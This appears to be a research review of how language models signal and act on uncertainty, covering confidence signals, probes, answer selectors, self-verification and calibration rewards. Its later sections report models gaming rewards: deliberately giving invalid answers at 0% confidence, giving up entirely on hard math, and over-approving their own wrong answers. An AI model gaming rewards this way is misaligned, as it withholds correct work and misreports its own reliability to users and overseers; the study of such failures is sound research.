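| Said "I don't know" | 44% | 3% |
| Accuracy | 27% | 9% |
| Confidence | 30% | 76% |

With the model's advice, people answered about 88% of the questions wrong. Without it, they answered 29% wrong if accuracy is a share of all questions, or 41% if it is a share of those they attempted. Their confidence was close to their accuracy without AI, but with AI they adopted the model's errors and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 67 points.

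This pattern held whether participants had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen without their asking. Many search engines and office programs now display AI answers that nobody requested, so the second condition is realistic.

When Marcoccia and colleagues used money to reward right answers and penalize wrong ones, people sought and followed the AI's advice less, answered more accurately and said "I don't know" more often, though still far less often than people without AI. The phrase "barely helped" in Constantin's article understates the effect of the incentives, which changed all of these behaviors, but it fairly reflects how far people remained from their behavior without AI.

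The advice in these experiments was wrong by design, so the experiments don't measure how people fare with advice that is usually right. In ordinary use, trusting a model that is right 80% of the time may serve people well on average, and rejecting its advice at random would make them worse off. They need a way to tell which answers to doubt, and answers about obscure film details offer few clues. Experts should do better with answers in their own field, although the lawyers in the Avianca case did not.

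The acceptance formula shows roughly how little protection such readers provide. Participants answered about 88% of the questions wrong, so they accepted at most 88% of the wrong advice. If readers of the 1,000 unchecked answers accept every right answer and 88% of the wrong ones, the error rate among the answers they accept is 0.176 ÷ 0.976, or 18%, compared with 20% if they accepted everything. On the hard questions, it falls only from 80% to 78%.

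## Can the model's own signals replace the missing verifier?

The model's own signals can replace the missing verifier only in part. Readers catch few errors unaided, but a system can use signals such as the model's stated confidence to decide which answers to show them. Several of these signals separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well on the kind of question that researchers tuned them on. They usually get worse on new kinds of question, and they miss errors that the model makes consistently.

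### Answering only above a threshold

In selective answering, a system shows an answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise replies "I don't know". A higher threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions that get an answer. It should also lower the error rate among the answers shown, if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A's stated confidence is always 70%. Model B's is 99% on 40 answers (38 right), 97% on 30 (22 right) and 95% on 30 (10 right). Model C matches Model B, except that its stated confidence is 99% instead of 95% on eight of its errors.

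| | ECE | AUROC | Show everything | Show 97% and above | Show only 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.00 | 0.50 | 30% wrong | nothing to show | nothing to show |
| Model B | 0.27 | 0.82 | 30% wrong | 14% wrong, coverage 70% | 5% wrong, coverage 40% |
| Model C | 0.28 | 0.65 | 30% wrong | 23% wrong, coverage 78% | 21% wrong, coverage 48% |

Model A has perfect calibration, but a confidence threshold can only show all of its answers or none. Model B is badly overconfident, but a threshold cuts its error rate to 5%. Model C has almost the same calibration error as Model B, but ten of its errors have the highest confidence level, so no threshold brings its error rate below 21%.

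Calibration still matters for choosing the threshold. Someone who wants at least 90% of the answers to be right might set Model B's threshold at 90%, and would then see all 30 errors. Grading a set of answers would show that Model B is right only about 73% of the time when it reports 97% confidence. Relabeling the confidence levels this way makes the threshold meaningful, but it doesn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC stays the same.

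### Six signals and their costs

| Signal | How to get it | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask for a number along with the answer | A few tokens |
| Answer-token probability | Read the probabilities that the model computed while writing | Almost none, given access to them |
| Agreement across samples | Ask again and count matching answers | A full response per extra sample |
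| Probe | Train a small predictor on the model's internal activations | Almost none, given access to them |
| Trained classifier | Train a second model to judge question and answer together | One short scoring pass |
| Self-check | Ask the same model whether its answer is right | From one token to another full chain of reasoning |

A model's stated confidence is the easiest signal to get, but its quality depends heavily on the model and the subject. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.942 on AIME but only 0.705 on SimpleQA. For Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.554, because the model gave the maximum confidence 97.7% of the time. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens, taken from the same single response, did better at 0.701,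 and probes scored between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on the layer and token position.

Token probabilities are less promising in reasoning models, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes it. One workaround is to use the probability the model assigns to each confidence level, instead of only the level it writes. If a model puts 60% of its probability on the 90–100% band and 40% on the 50–60% band, the weighted average of the midpoints gives a confidence of 79%, whereas the written answer would be the top band. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.836 with this method on familiar kinds of question, and 0.877 after an extra fine-tuning step. On unfamiliar kinds, fine-tuning improved the Brier score from 0.312 to 0.228. The original score was worse than the 0.25 that a constant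 confidence of 50% would get.

### Asking more than once

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement across samples on 17 tasks. They used three reasoning models, two trained with RLVR and one distilled from R1. They also tried a simple combination:

combined score = ½ × share of samples that agree + ½ × average stated confidence of those samples

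If two attempts at the divisor question both give 91, with confidences of 95% and 90%, the combined score is 0.96. If one gives 91 with 95% confidence and the other gives 55, the score for 91 drops to about 0.73.

| AUROC | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Agreement, 2 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
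| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Combining stated confidence with sample agreement worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. This is probably because two samples can only agree or disagree, which sorts answers into just two groups, and stated confidence then ranks the answers within each group. The second sample requires another full chain of reasoning, which doubles the computation per answer. In law, the hardest subject, stated confidence from a single sample had an AUROC of 0.574, and combining the signals across eight samples raised it only to 0.681.

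The signal that looks best can depend on the measure. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 science questions from GPQA and found that agreement correlated best with correctness. But stated confidence gave a lower average error rate over all coverage levels, 30% compared with 44% for agreement. With so few questions, these differences could be noise. The paper concludes that no signal it tested was reliable enough to decide alone when to abstain.

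### Reading correctness from hidden states

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether reasoning models carry information about their own correctness that they fail to use. A long chain of reasoning often reaches several intermediate answers before the final one, so they proceeded as follows:

1. They split each chain where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" signaled a new attempt.
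2. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the intermediate answer from each part and compared it with the answer key.
3. They recorded the activations in the model's last layer at the end of each part.
4. They trained a small neural network to predict from those activations whether the intermediate answer was right. In many cases the best version was a plain linear probe.

For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.03 on the MATH problem set, but its AUROC on logic puzzles was 0.67. A probe on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did much worse on MATH, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens the signal. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites later work that also decoded correctness from instruction-tuned models. In that work, pushing the activations in the "correct" direction didn't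 consistently raise accuracy, so the signal may help detect errors but not fix them.

To test whether the model used this information, Zhang and colleagues stopped its reasoning once the probe's confidence in an intermediate answer passed 0.9. Accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens, so it had often kept reasoning after its activations already indicated a right answer. This is good evidence that the model left information unused, but the experiment only tested using the probe to stop early on right answers, not to withhold wrong ones.

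### Do probes carry over to new domains?

Zhang and colleagues' probe transferred fairly well within mathematics. When trained on MATH, it had an AUROC of 0.83 on school problems and 0.76 on AIME, although its ECE rose to 0.28 on AIME. The AUROC of a probe trained on school problems fell to 0.56 on logic puzzles, which is close to chance. These figures are for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The paper's tables for five other models all repeat the same in-domain scores, presumably by mistake, so the comparisons in them are less trustworthy.

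A much larger test found weaker signals. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, collected 347,496 responses from six reasoning models. They trained more than ten kinds of estimator, including Zhang and colleagues' probe, on ten data sets and tested them on six others covering medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning. A classifier that used the written reasoning but not the activations had the best average AUROC, 0.672, about the same as Model C's in the example. Another method had the best ECE, 0.148. More elaborate processing of the activations gave no reliable improvement.

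*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) reports a similar test on code. Two models wrote programs and then answered Yes or No when asked whether each program was correct. Probes predicted either whether the program would pass its tests or whether the model's Yes or No was right. The probes in the table were trained on LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic puzzles, and tested on BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that use software libraries. The last column uses only the probability the model gave to its Yes or No.

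| AUROC | Probe on LiveCodeBench | Same probe on BigCodeBench | Probe trained on BigCodeBench | Yes/No probability on BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the program right? (Qwen3-Coder-30B) | 0.844 | 0.656 | 0.688 | 0.650 |
| Is the program right? (gpt-oss-20b) | 0.793 | 0.575 | 0.649 | 0.648 |
| Is the Yes or No right? (Qwen3-Coder-30B) | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.639 | 0.552 |
| Is the Yes or No right? (gpt-oss-20b) | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.507 | 0.598 |

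Part of each drop is not due to transfer, because BigCodeBench is harder to predict even for a probe trained on it. This is clearest in the last gpt-oss-20b row. Even so, one of the four transferred probes was only about level with the Yes/No probability, which needs no training data, and the other three did clearly worse.

Changing the programming language hurt the probes less. Scores for probes on Qwen3-Coder-30B's programs fell from 0.878 to 0.790, still above the Yes/No probability's 0.755, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Campos and colleagues also looked for a more robust signal by locating the few directions in the activations that control the Yes or No verdict. They copied those directions from one program's activations into another's and checked that the verdict changed to match. When judging Qwen3-Coder-30B's verdicts in a new language, a probe on these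 directions scored 0.728, compared with 0.668 for an ordinary probe. The advantage disappeared with gpt-oss-20b and wasn't consistent across benchmarks.

Much of the probes' signal reflects the difficulty of the problem. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, AUROC under a change of language was between 0.58 and 0.64. A system that shows one answer per question can still use such a signal as a warning, but the signal is much less useful for picking the best of several attempts.

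### Training the model to abstain or selecting its answers

A developer with graded examples can use them to teach the model when to abstain, or leave the model alone and train a classifier to screen its answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two in October 2026. They used Qwen3-14B, without long reasoning, on short factual questions. If the user asks for a confidence threshold τ, the score is

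- 1 − τ for a right answer
- −τ for a wrong answer
- 0 for abstaining

This is Kalai and colleagues' penalty on a different scale, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above τ.

The reinforcement learning runs used this score as the reward, and the model learned to either answer or write "IDK". For answer selection, the simplest filter used P(True), the probability the original model gives to "True" rather than "False" when asked whether its answer is correct. The trained selector was a copy of the model trained on 8,000 graded answers to make the same judgment. Terven and colleagues then calibrated both on 500 more questions. The results are averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which was used in the reinforcement learning.

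| | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: errors among answers | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: errors among answers | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best of four reinforcement learning variants | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| P(True), uncalibrated | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | 70.4% | −0.229 |
| P(True), calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 63.6% | −0.031 |
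| Trained selector, calibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | none | 0 | none | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the calibrated P(True) filter did. At the 0.65 threshold, both answered about 40% of the questions, but 16.2% of the selector's answers were wrong, compared with 23.0% for P(True). At 0.85, the selector answered 21% of the questions with an error rate of 11.3%, while P(True) let through only two of 2,000 answers. Calibration changed P(True)'s scores but not its AUROC, which was 0.779, compared with 0.852 for the selector.

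The reinforcement learning results are less informative. Each run used 504 questions, compared with 2,000 for the selector, and scores varied too much between runs to establish which variant was best. Also, when none of the sampled responses to a question abstained, a stricter threshold lowered every reward by the same amount, so the advantages didn't change. The study therefore supports answer selection when compute is limited (selector runs took about 40 minutes and reinforcement learning runs about two hours), but it doesn't show that a model can't learn to abstain.

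Terven and colleagues calibrated the selector on TriviaQA, and it did poorly on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions. Its AUROC there was a respectable 0.787, but at the 0.65 threshold, 45.7% of the answers it showed were wrong, when at most 35% should have been. Strict grading explains some of this, because a partial review found right answers that the automatic grader had rejected. With those corrected, the selector's average score was −0.004, still no better than abstaining every time.

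### Training one model to solve and to check

A self-check needs no second model, but untrained self-checks are weak. In Campos and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-Coder-30B approved 72% of its own BigCodeBench programs, although only 40% passed the tests. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), R1-Distill-8B got a better Brier score on a set of school science questions from a True/False self-check (0.360) than from the likelihood of its answers (0.427), but both scores are worse than a constant estimate of 50% would get.

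Ordinary RLVR doesn't seem to fix this. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compared methods in which a Qwen2.5-7B model judges whether its own mathematics answers are correct. After ordinary RLVR, 41.7% of the answers and 46.6% of the judgments were right. The two percentages would be equal if the model approved every answer, so it probably approved nearly all of them.

FABSVer trains the model to write the answer and the judgment in a single response, which suits single-sample use. It raised the average share of right judgments to 73.7% and answer accuracy to 44.1%. On some benchmarks, though, the judgments were right less often than if the model had called every answer incorrect. They were right 85.8% of the time on AIME, where that baseline would have scored 86.2%, and 47.5% of the time on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, where it would have scored 64.6%.

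The reward may be partly responsible. A right answer earns 1 with a right judgment and 0.5 with a wrong one, while a wrong answer earns 0.25 with a right judgment and 0 otherwise. If the answer is right with probability p, then on average

"Correct" earns p, and "Incorrect" earns 0.5p + 0.25(1 − p)

Answering "correct" gives a higher expected reward whenever p is above one third, so the reward encourages the model to approve many answers that are more likely wrong than right.

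Training a model to check solutions can also make it better at solving problems. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models only to judge their own solutions. One of them averaged 21.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 20.2% when trained to solve problems directly. It also wrote shorter solutions.

All of this training used problems with answer keys. Proofs in ordinary language have none, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built a substitute. Mathematicians graded model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier model learned to predict the grades. Since it could give the right grade while inventing a flaw, another model checked that the flaws it listed were real. The proof-writing model had tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. Its new reward was

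0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the model's assessment of it

A worthless proof could earn a reward of 0.24 if the model correctly graded it 0, but nothing if the model graded it 1. The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using up to 16 rounds of revision and a rule that a proof had to pass 64 checks in a row. Human experts graded the proofs, so the learned checking did work on problems without an automatic verifier. But the checker was trained on expert grades for the same kind of problem, and nobody has shown that it transfers to fields such as medicine or law.

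A successor, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), shows how much a strict check reduces coverage. The team used versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra to write and check proofs, but dropped the reward for self-assessment. They tested several acceptance rules on 300 proofs. A jury of three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) decided which proofs were right.

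| Acceptance rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| General model, all 8 checks | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| One specialist (fine-tuned), all 8 checks | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Two specialists, all 16 checks | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Two specialists, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Two specialists, at least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The system used the unanimous rule and earned a gold medal at the 2026 IMO, with 30 of 42 points. It could tolerate a high rejection rate because it could keep revising rejected proofs. The whole effort used about 4,800 GPU-hours. A chatbot that gives one answer can't keep revising, so under the same rule its users would not get four-fifths of the correct proofs.

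### Errors that the solver and the checker share

Suppose a model is asked to sum the divisors of 36 but doesn't count 36 itself as a divisor. It adds 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 12 and 18, and answers 55. When it checks its work, it leaves out 36 again, finds that the sum is right and accepts the answer. Further attempts give the same answer, and a probe may well find nothing unusual, because the model worked the same way it does when it is right.

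Let s be the share of a model's errors that come from such misconceptions and pass every check, and let b be the chance that any other error passes one check. If the checks are otherwise independent, the share of errors that survive k checks is

s + (1 − s)bᵏ

If s = 10% and b = 30%, then 37% of errors survive one check and 11% survive four. At least 10% survive even after 64 checks.

In Moshkov and colleagues' results, 25 proofs passed all 16 checks, but the jury found that two of them were not fully right. One had only a small formal gap, but the other relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample disproved its conclusion. All three versions of Nemotron had given both proofs full marks in every check, so stricter voting among them wouldn't have caught either flaw.

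A checker from another company may miss the same errors as the system's internal checkers. At the IMO, the official graders gave the system's proofs for two of the six problems one point each. Both the internal checkers and the outside jury had scored those proofs higher, and overestimated the total by about two points. The error rates in the table above are also based on the jury's verdicts, so they would leave out any mistake that the jury shares with Nemotron.

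Different training helps somewhat. One Nemotron specialist on its own accepted eight wrong proofs from the test set. The other specialist caught six of them, and the general model caught only two.

### Which signals suit a single answer?

Agreement and repeated checking need several responses, so they can't be used when the first answer goes straight to the user. A user of an ordinary chatbot can still ask it for a confidence number. With a large reasoning model, a low number is a useful warning on a mathematics or science question, but a high number means much less on an obscure fact or a point of law. For an important question, asking again in a new conversation is probably worth the wait, since a second sample improved the ranking in every subject that Del and colleagues tested.

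A company that runs its own model can use probes and trained selectors, which add little computation to each answer and rank answers better than untrained signals do on familiar kinds of question. But someone has to grade a sample of answers from the field where the company will use these filters, to train them and set their thresholds. Terven and colleagues used 2,500 questions for this. In medicine or law, experts could grade that many answers even if no automatic verifier exists. For open research problems, where nobody knows the answers, the company would have to use a threshold set on easier questions and could not measure the resulting error rate.

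## Can the reward be changed so that the model reports or acts on its doubt?

Changing the reward can make a model report or act on its doubt, at least on questions like those in the training set. If the reward depends on the confidence a model states, that confidence can become much more accurate with little loss of right answers. Rewards for abstaining are harder to get right, because a model can learn to decline every question or lose the ability to decline any. On unfamiliar questions, the trained models still separate right answers from wrong ones better than before, but they can remain far too confident. All of these methods need an answer key or another verifier during training.

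### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer, and subtracted the squared error of that number from the usual reward:

reward = v − (q − v)²

Here v is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. A right answer therefore earns 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

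p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term disappears when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, which earns p² on average. Giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would earn 0, less than the average for any answer with some chance of being right and honestly stated confidence. Suppose that, given the model's reasoning, the answer 91 has a 70% chance of being right and 55 has a 30% chance. With honest confidence, 91 earns 0.49 on average and 55 earns 0.09. Claiming 100% confidence in 91 reduces its average reward to 0.40.

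Under a binary reward, a question has no effect on training if every response fails. If the reward also subtracts the squared error of the model's stated confidence, a wrong answer stated at 90% earns −0.81 and one stated at 20% earns −0.04, so training lowers the model's confidence even on questions where no answer could pass. But this reward never favors abstaining. "I don't know" with 0% confidence earns 0, while a guess that has probability p of being right, stated at confidence p, earns p² on average, which is slightly more than 0 even when p is small. The model therefore reports its doubt but still answers, and the user or the surrounding software has to act on that doubt.

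### Which rewards can a model game?

Squared error is not the only scoring rule that makes honest probabilities the best choice. Logarithmic scoring does too, but it fails when combined with a reward for correctness. A right answer then earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q), so an honest model earns on average

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

If an answer has a 50% chance of being right and is stated with 50% confidence, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving one whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

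Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task. Qwen2.5-7B saw up to five draws from five options with hidden probabilities and had to predict the next draw. With the logarithmic reward, it gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, so it had zero accuracy and perfect calibration. With squared error, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. The logarithmic reward didn't cause this failure on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for squared error.

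Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe in general. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. A model can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose if

- higher confidence never lowers f and never raises g;
- q × f′(q) + (1 − q) × g′(q) = 0 at every q, which makes honesty the best policy;
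- f is at least as large as g when confidence is close to zero.

The last condition matters because, for an honest model, the average reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). If a right answer earned less than a wrong one at the same confidence, the model would earn more by becoming less accurate. Doubling the weight on squared error causes this, since a right answer stated with 10% confidence then earns −0.62 and a wrong one earns −0.02.

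They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with both kinds of reward. The table gives accuracy on the hardest questions in each of three sets, and f − g at 5% confidence, calculated from the formulas.

| Reward | Can a model game it? | f − g at 5% | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA, two sources removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | no | 1.00 | 32.3% | 41.9% | 21.0% |
| Squared error, weight 1 | no | 0.10 | 31.2% | 39.8% | 20.3% |
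| Hybrid of squared error and log | no | 0.05 | 31.7% | 29.2% | 19.2% |
| Squared error, weight 2 | yes | −0.80 | 31.9% | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Log, weight 1 | yes | −1.94 | 27.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Log, weight 0.19 | only below 0.5% confidence | 0.45 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 20.9% |

On DeepMath, the model learned to give up completely under two of the rewards that it could game. On HotpotQA, it gave up selectively, as the theory predicts. With squared error at weight 2, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Some final responses were just "Unknown", with 0% confidence. On BigMath, the same reward did almost no harm, although the model got only a third of the hard questions right. So a model won't necessarily learn to game a reward that can be gamed, which may be why Damani and colleagues saw no collapse on HotpotQA.

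The hybrid reward has the opposite problem. It meets all three conditions, yet accuracy on the hard DeepMath questions fell from 41.9% to 29.2%. The conditions describe which policy earns the most reward, but training may not reach it.

### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict during training. They define the model's confidence on a question as an average over all the responses it might write, and assume that right responses have higher confidence than wrong ones. Making right responses more likely then raises the average. If the model is already overconfident, calibration requires lowering it, so the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in opposing directions.

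The derivation treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, but the accuracy update changes it. Suppose half of a model's responses are right, with 95% confidence, and the other half are wrong, with 85% confidence. Average confidence is 90%, which is 40 points above accuracy. If training makes 60% of the responses right, average confidence rises to 91%, but the gap shrinks to 31 points. With a squared-error loss, including this effect removes the conflict for every overconfident model, because a shift toward right responses always raises accuracy by more than it raises average confidence.

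The formula for Damani and colleagues' reward suggests a different reason why accuracy might suffer. At the same stated confidence q, a right answer gets 2q more reward than a wrong one, whereas under a binary reward the difference is always 1. The incentive to be right is therefore stronger than usual at 90% confidence (1.8) but much weaker at 5% (0.1). Once a model has learned to state low confidence on a hard problem, a rare success gets hardly more reward than another failure, so training does little to make success more common. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation can restore the signal if all the responses state similar confidence.) This is compatible with the proof that the best policy is both accurate and honest. If the model states its confidence honestly, its average reward is p², where p is its probability of being right. That reward is highest at p = 1, but it is nearly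 flat close to zero, where learning on hard problems has to start.

To avoid interference between the two goals, Ma and colleagues developed DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization):

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a separator, then its confidence.
2. The tokens before the separator get an advantage based only on whether the answer is right.
3. The confidence tokens get an advantage based only on how close the stated number is to a target. The target is a weighted average of the response's own correctness (1 or 0) and the share of responses in the group that are right.

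Each cell below gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC for Qwen3-8B without long reasoning. On the mathematics sets, all three versions stated their confidence.

| Test | Ordinary GRPO | Damani and colleagues' reward | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0%, 0.105, 0.475 | 90.2%, 0.051, 0.782 | 90.2%, 0.049, 0.861 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0%, 0.515, 0.556 | 32.8%, 0.224, 0.823 | 41.6%, 0.188, 0.914 |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3%, 0.593, 0.568 | 24.1%, 0.134, 0.621 | 28.3%, 0.130, 0.951 |
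| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | 32.0%, 0.393, 0.693 | 26.7%, 0.231, 0.785 | 31.4%, 0.223, 0.796 |

The model trained with the earlier reward lost accuracy on the three hard tests but not on MATH-500, as expected from the shrinking incentive. Averaged over five mathematics sets, its accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 60.8% for the DCPO model. The GRPO model averaged 57.4% when it had to state a confidence and 60.4% when Ma and colleagues read its confidence from token probabilities. The model trained with the earlier reward was less than a point below the GRPO model that had to state a confidence.

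The best evidence for separating the two rewards is an ablation by Ma and colleagues. Without the separation, DCPO's average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and its ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. However, when Damani and colleagues trained only the uncertainty analysis and confidence after ordinary RLVR, the model was as accurate on HotpotQA as with their joint reward, but its confidence was much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53 against 0.69). AIME also has only 30 problems a year, so a difference of a few points there could be noise.

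DCPO also has a theoretical weakness, because it measures the distance to the target by absolute error. Tan and colleagues point out that this is not a proper scoring rule, so a model can sometimes score better by misstating its confidence. In the divisor question, four of sixteen responses were right. If the two parts of the target are weighted equally, the target is 62.5% for a right response and 12.5% for a wrong one. To minimize the average absolute error, the model should state 62.5% whenever a response is more likely right than wrong, whether its chance of being right is 60% or 95%. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee the good ECE found in these tests.

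### Rewards for abstaining

A three-way reward (1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer) can push a model into declining every question. In *KARL*, this happened quickly with a batch size of 64. Larger batches prevented this, but accuracy still dropped early in training.

*KARL* prevents this by rewarding abstention only when no response in the group is right, and by using a plain binary reward on half of the data in the first stage. When the first stage used the binary reward on all of the data, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because it no longer produced any abstentions for the second stage to reward. It ended up answering 55.5% of questions correctly and 44.5% incorrectly, and declining none. This suggests that an abstention reward may come too late for a model that has already been through ordinary RLVR, unless another step first gets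 it to say "I don't know" again.

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule with groups of 16. But one successful attempt doesn't mean that a user who sees a single answer should trust it. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward for abstaining on the estimated probability that fewer than half of the model's answers to the question are right. The table compares the rewards for a group with one right answer, two abstentions and five wrong answers.

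| Reward design | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| *KARL* | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Huang and colleagues, abstention part | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.5 to 1 | 0.44 | −1.5 to −1 |

Only one answer in six is right here, so a user who reads a single response would be better off with "I don't know". The middle two designs penalize "I don't know" because the group contains a correct answer. In the last row, the exact rewards for answers depend on the model's token probabilities, so a confident error earns a lower reward than a hesitant one.

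Most of these rewards give credit for any "I don't know", even one with a false explanation, like that of the model that declined the blackboard problem because it supposedly had infinitely many solutions. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) give 0.3 for declining an unanswerable question and another 0.7 if a small judge model finds that the response correctly identifies what is missing. They report that a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way roughly matched much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1, in handling unanswerable questions. The training takes more work to prepare because every unanswerable question needs a reference explanation.

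### Letting the user set the acceptable risk

A fixed penalty builds one threshold into the model, but a user brainstorming ideas can tolerate more errors than one checking a drug dose. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways of letting users choose the threshold. All three started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and used about 17,000 mathematics problems.

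In the most direct method, the prompt stated a threshold t, drawn at random for each training problem, and each error lost t/(1 − t) points. The method failed because the model's refusals hardly depended on t, and the model refused to answer too often even when errors carried no penalty.

The second method had the model always answer and state a confidence q, and left the threshold to the software, which shows the answer only if q is at least t. For training, Wu and colleagues averaged the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, the average works out at

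2qv − q²

This is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward, which can therefore be read as the average score of a model whose user is equally likely to have any threshold.

The table gives results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA, whose factual questions were unlike anything in this training. Each cell gives accuracy, calibration error and AUROC. The calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't sort answers into groups.

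| Model | BeyondAIME | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 29.1%, 0.632, 0.715 | 6.2%, 0.821, 0.561 |
| After ordinary RLVR | 36.1%, 0.560, 0.786 | not reported |
| After training on stated confidence | 39.5%, 0.177, 0.902 | 5.8%, 0.459, 0.704 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4%, 0.431, 0.699 | 54.5%, 0.451, 0.556 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0%, 0.160, 0.706 | 43.8%, 0.098, 0.838 |

On mathematics, the small model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than either of the much larger models, which newer ones have since replaced. It was also slightly more accurate than after ordinary RLVR. (Ordinary RLVR itself raised AUROC from 0.715 to 0.786 in this experiment, further evidence that it doesn't always make stated confidence less informative.)

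The SimpleQA results only partly support the conclusion Wu and colleagues draw from them, that calibration is a skill that transfers independently of knowledge. The rise in AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704 shows that the model became better at telling which of its factual answers to doubt. But a calibration error of 0.459 with 5.8% accuracy implies an average stated confidence of about 50%. Matching Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error is not impressive, because a model that is wrong 94% of the time could come much closer to zero by always stating low confidence. With a threshold of 50%, the software would still show a wrong answer to at least 40% of the questions.

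The third method took the confidence from the critic, the part of PPO that learns to estimate the reward, instead of asking the model for a number. The critic's calibration error was only 0.061 on BeyondAIME but 0.665 on SimpleQA, where stated confidence did better.

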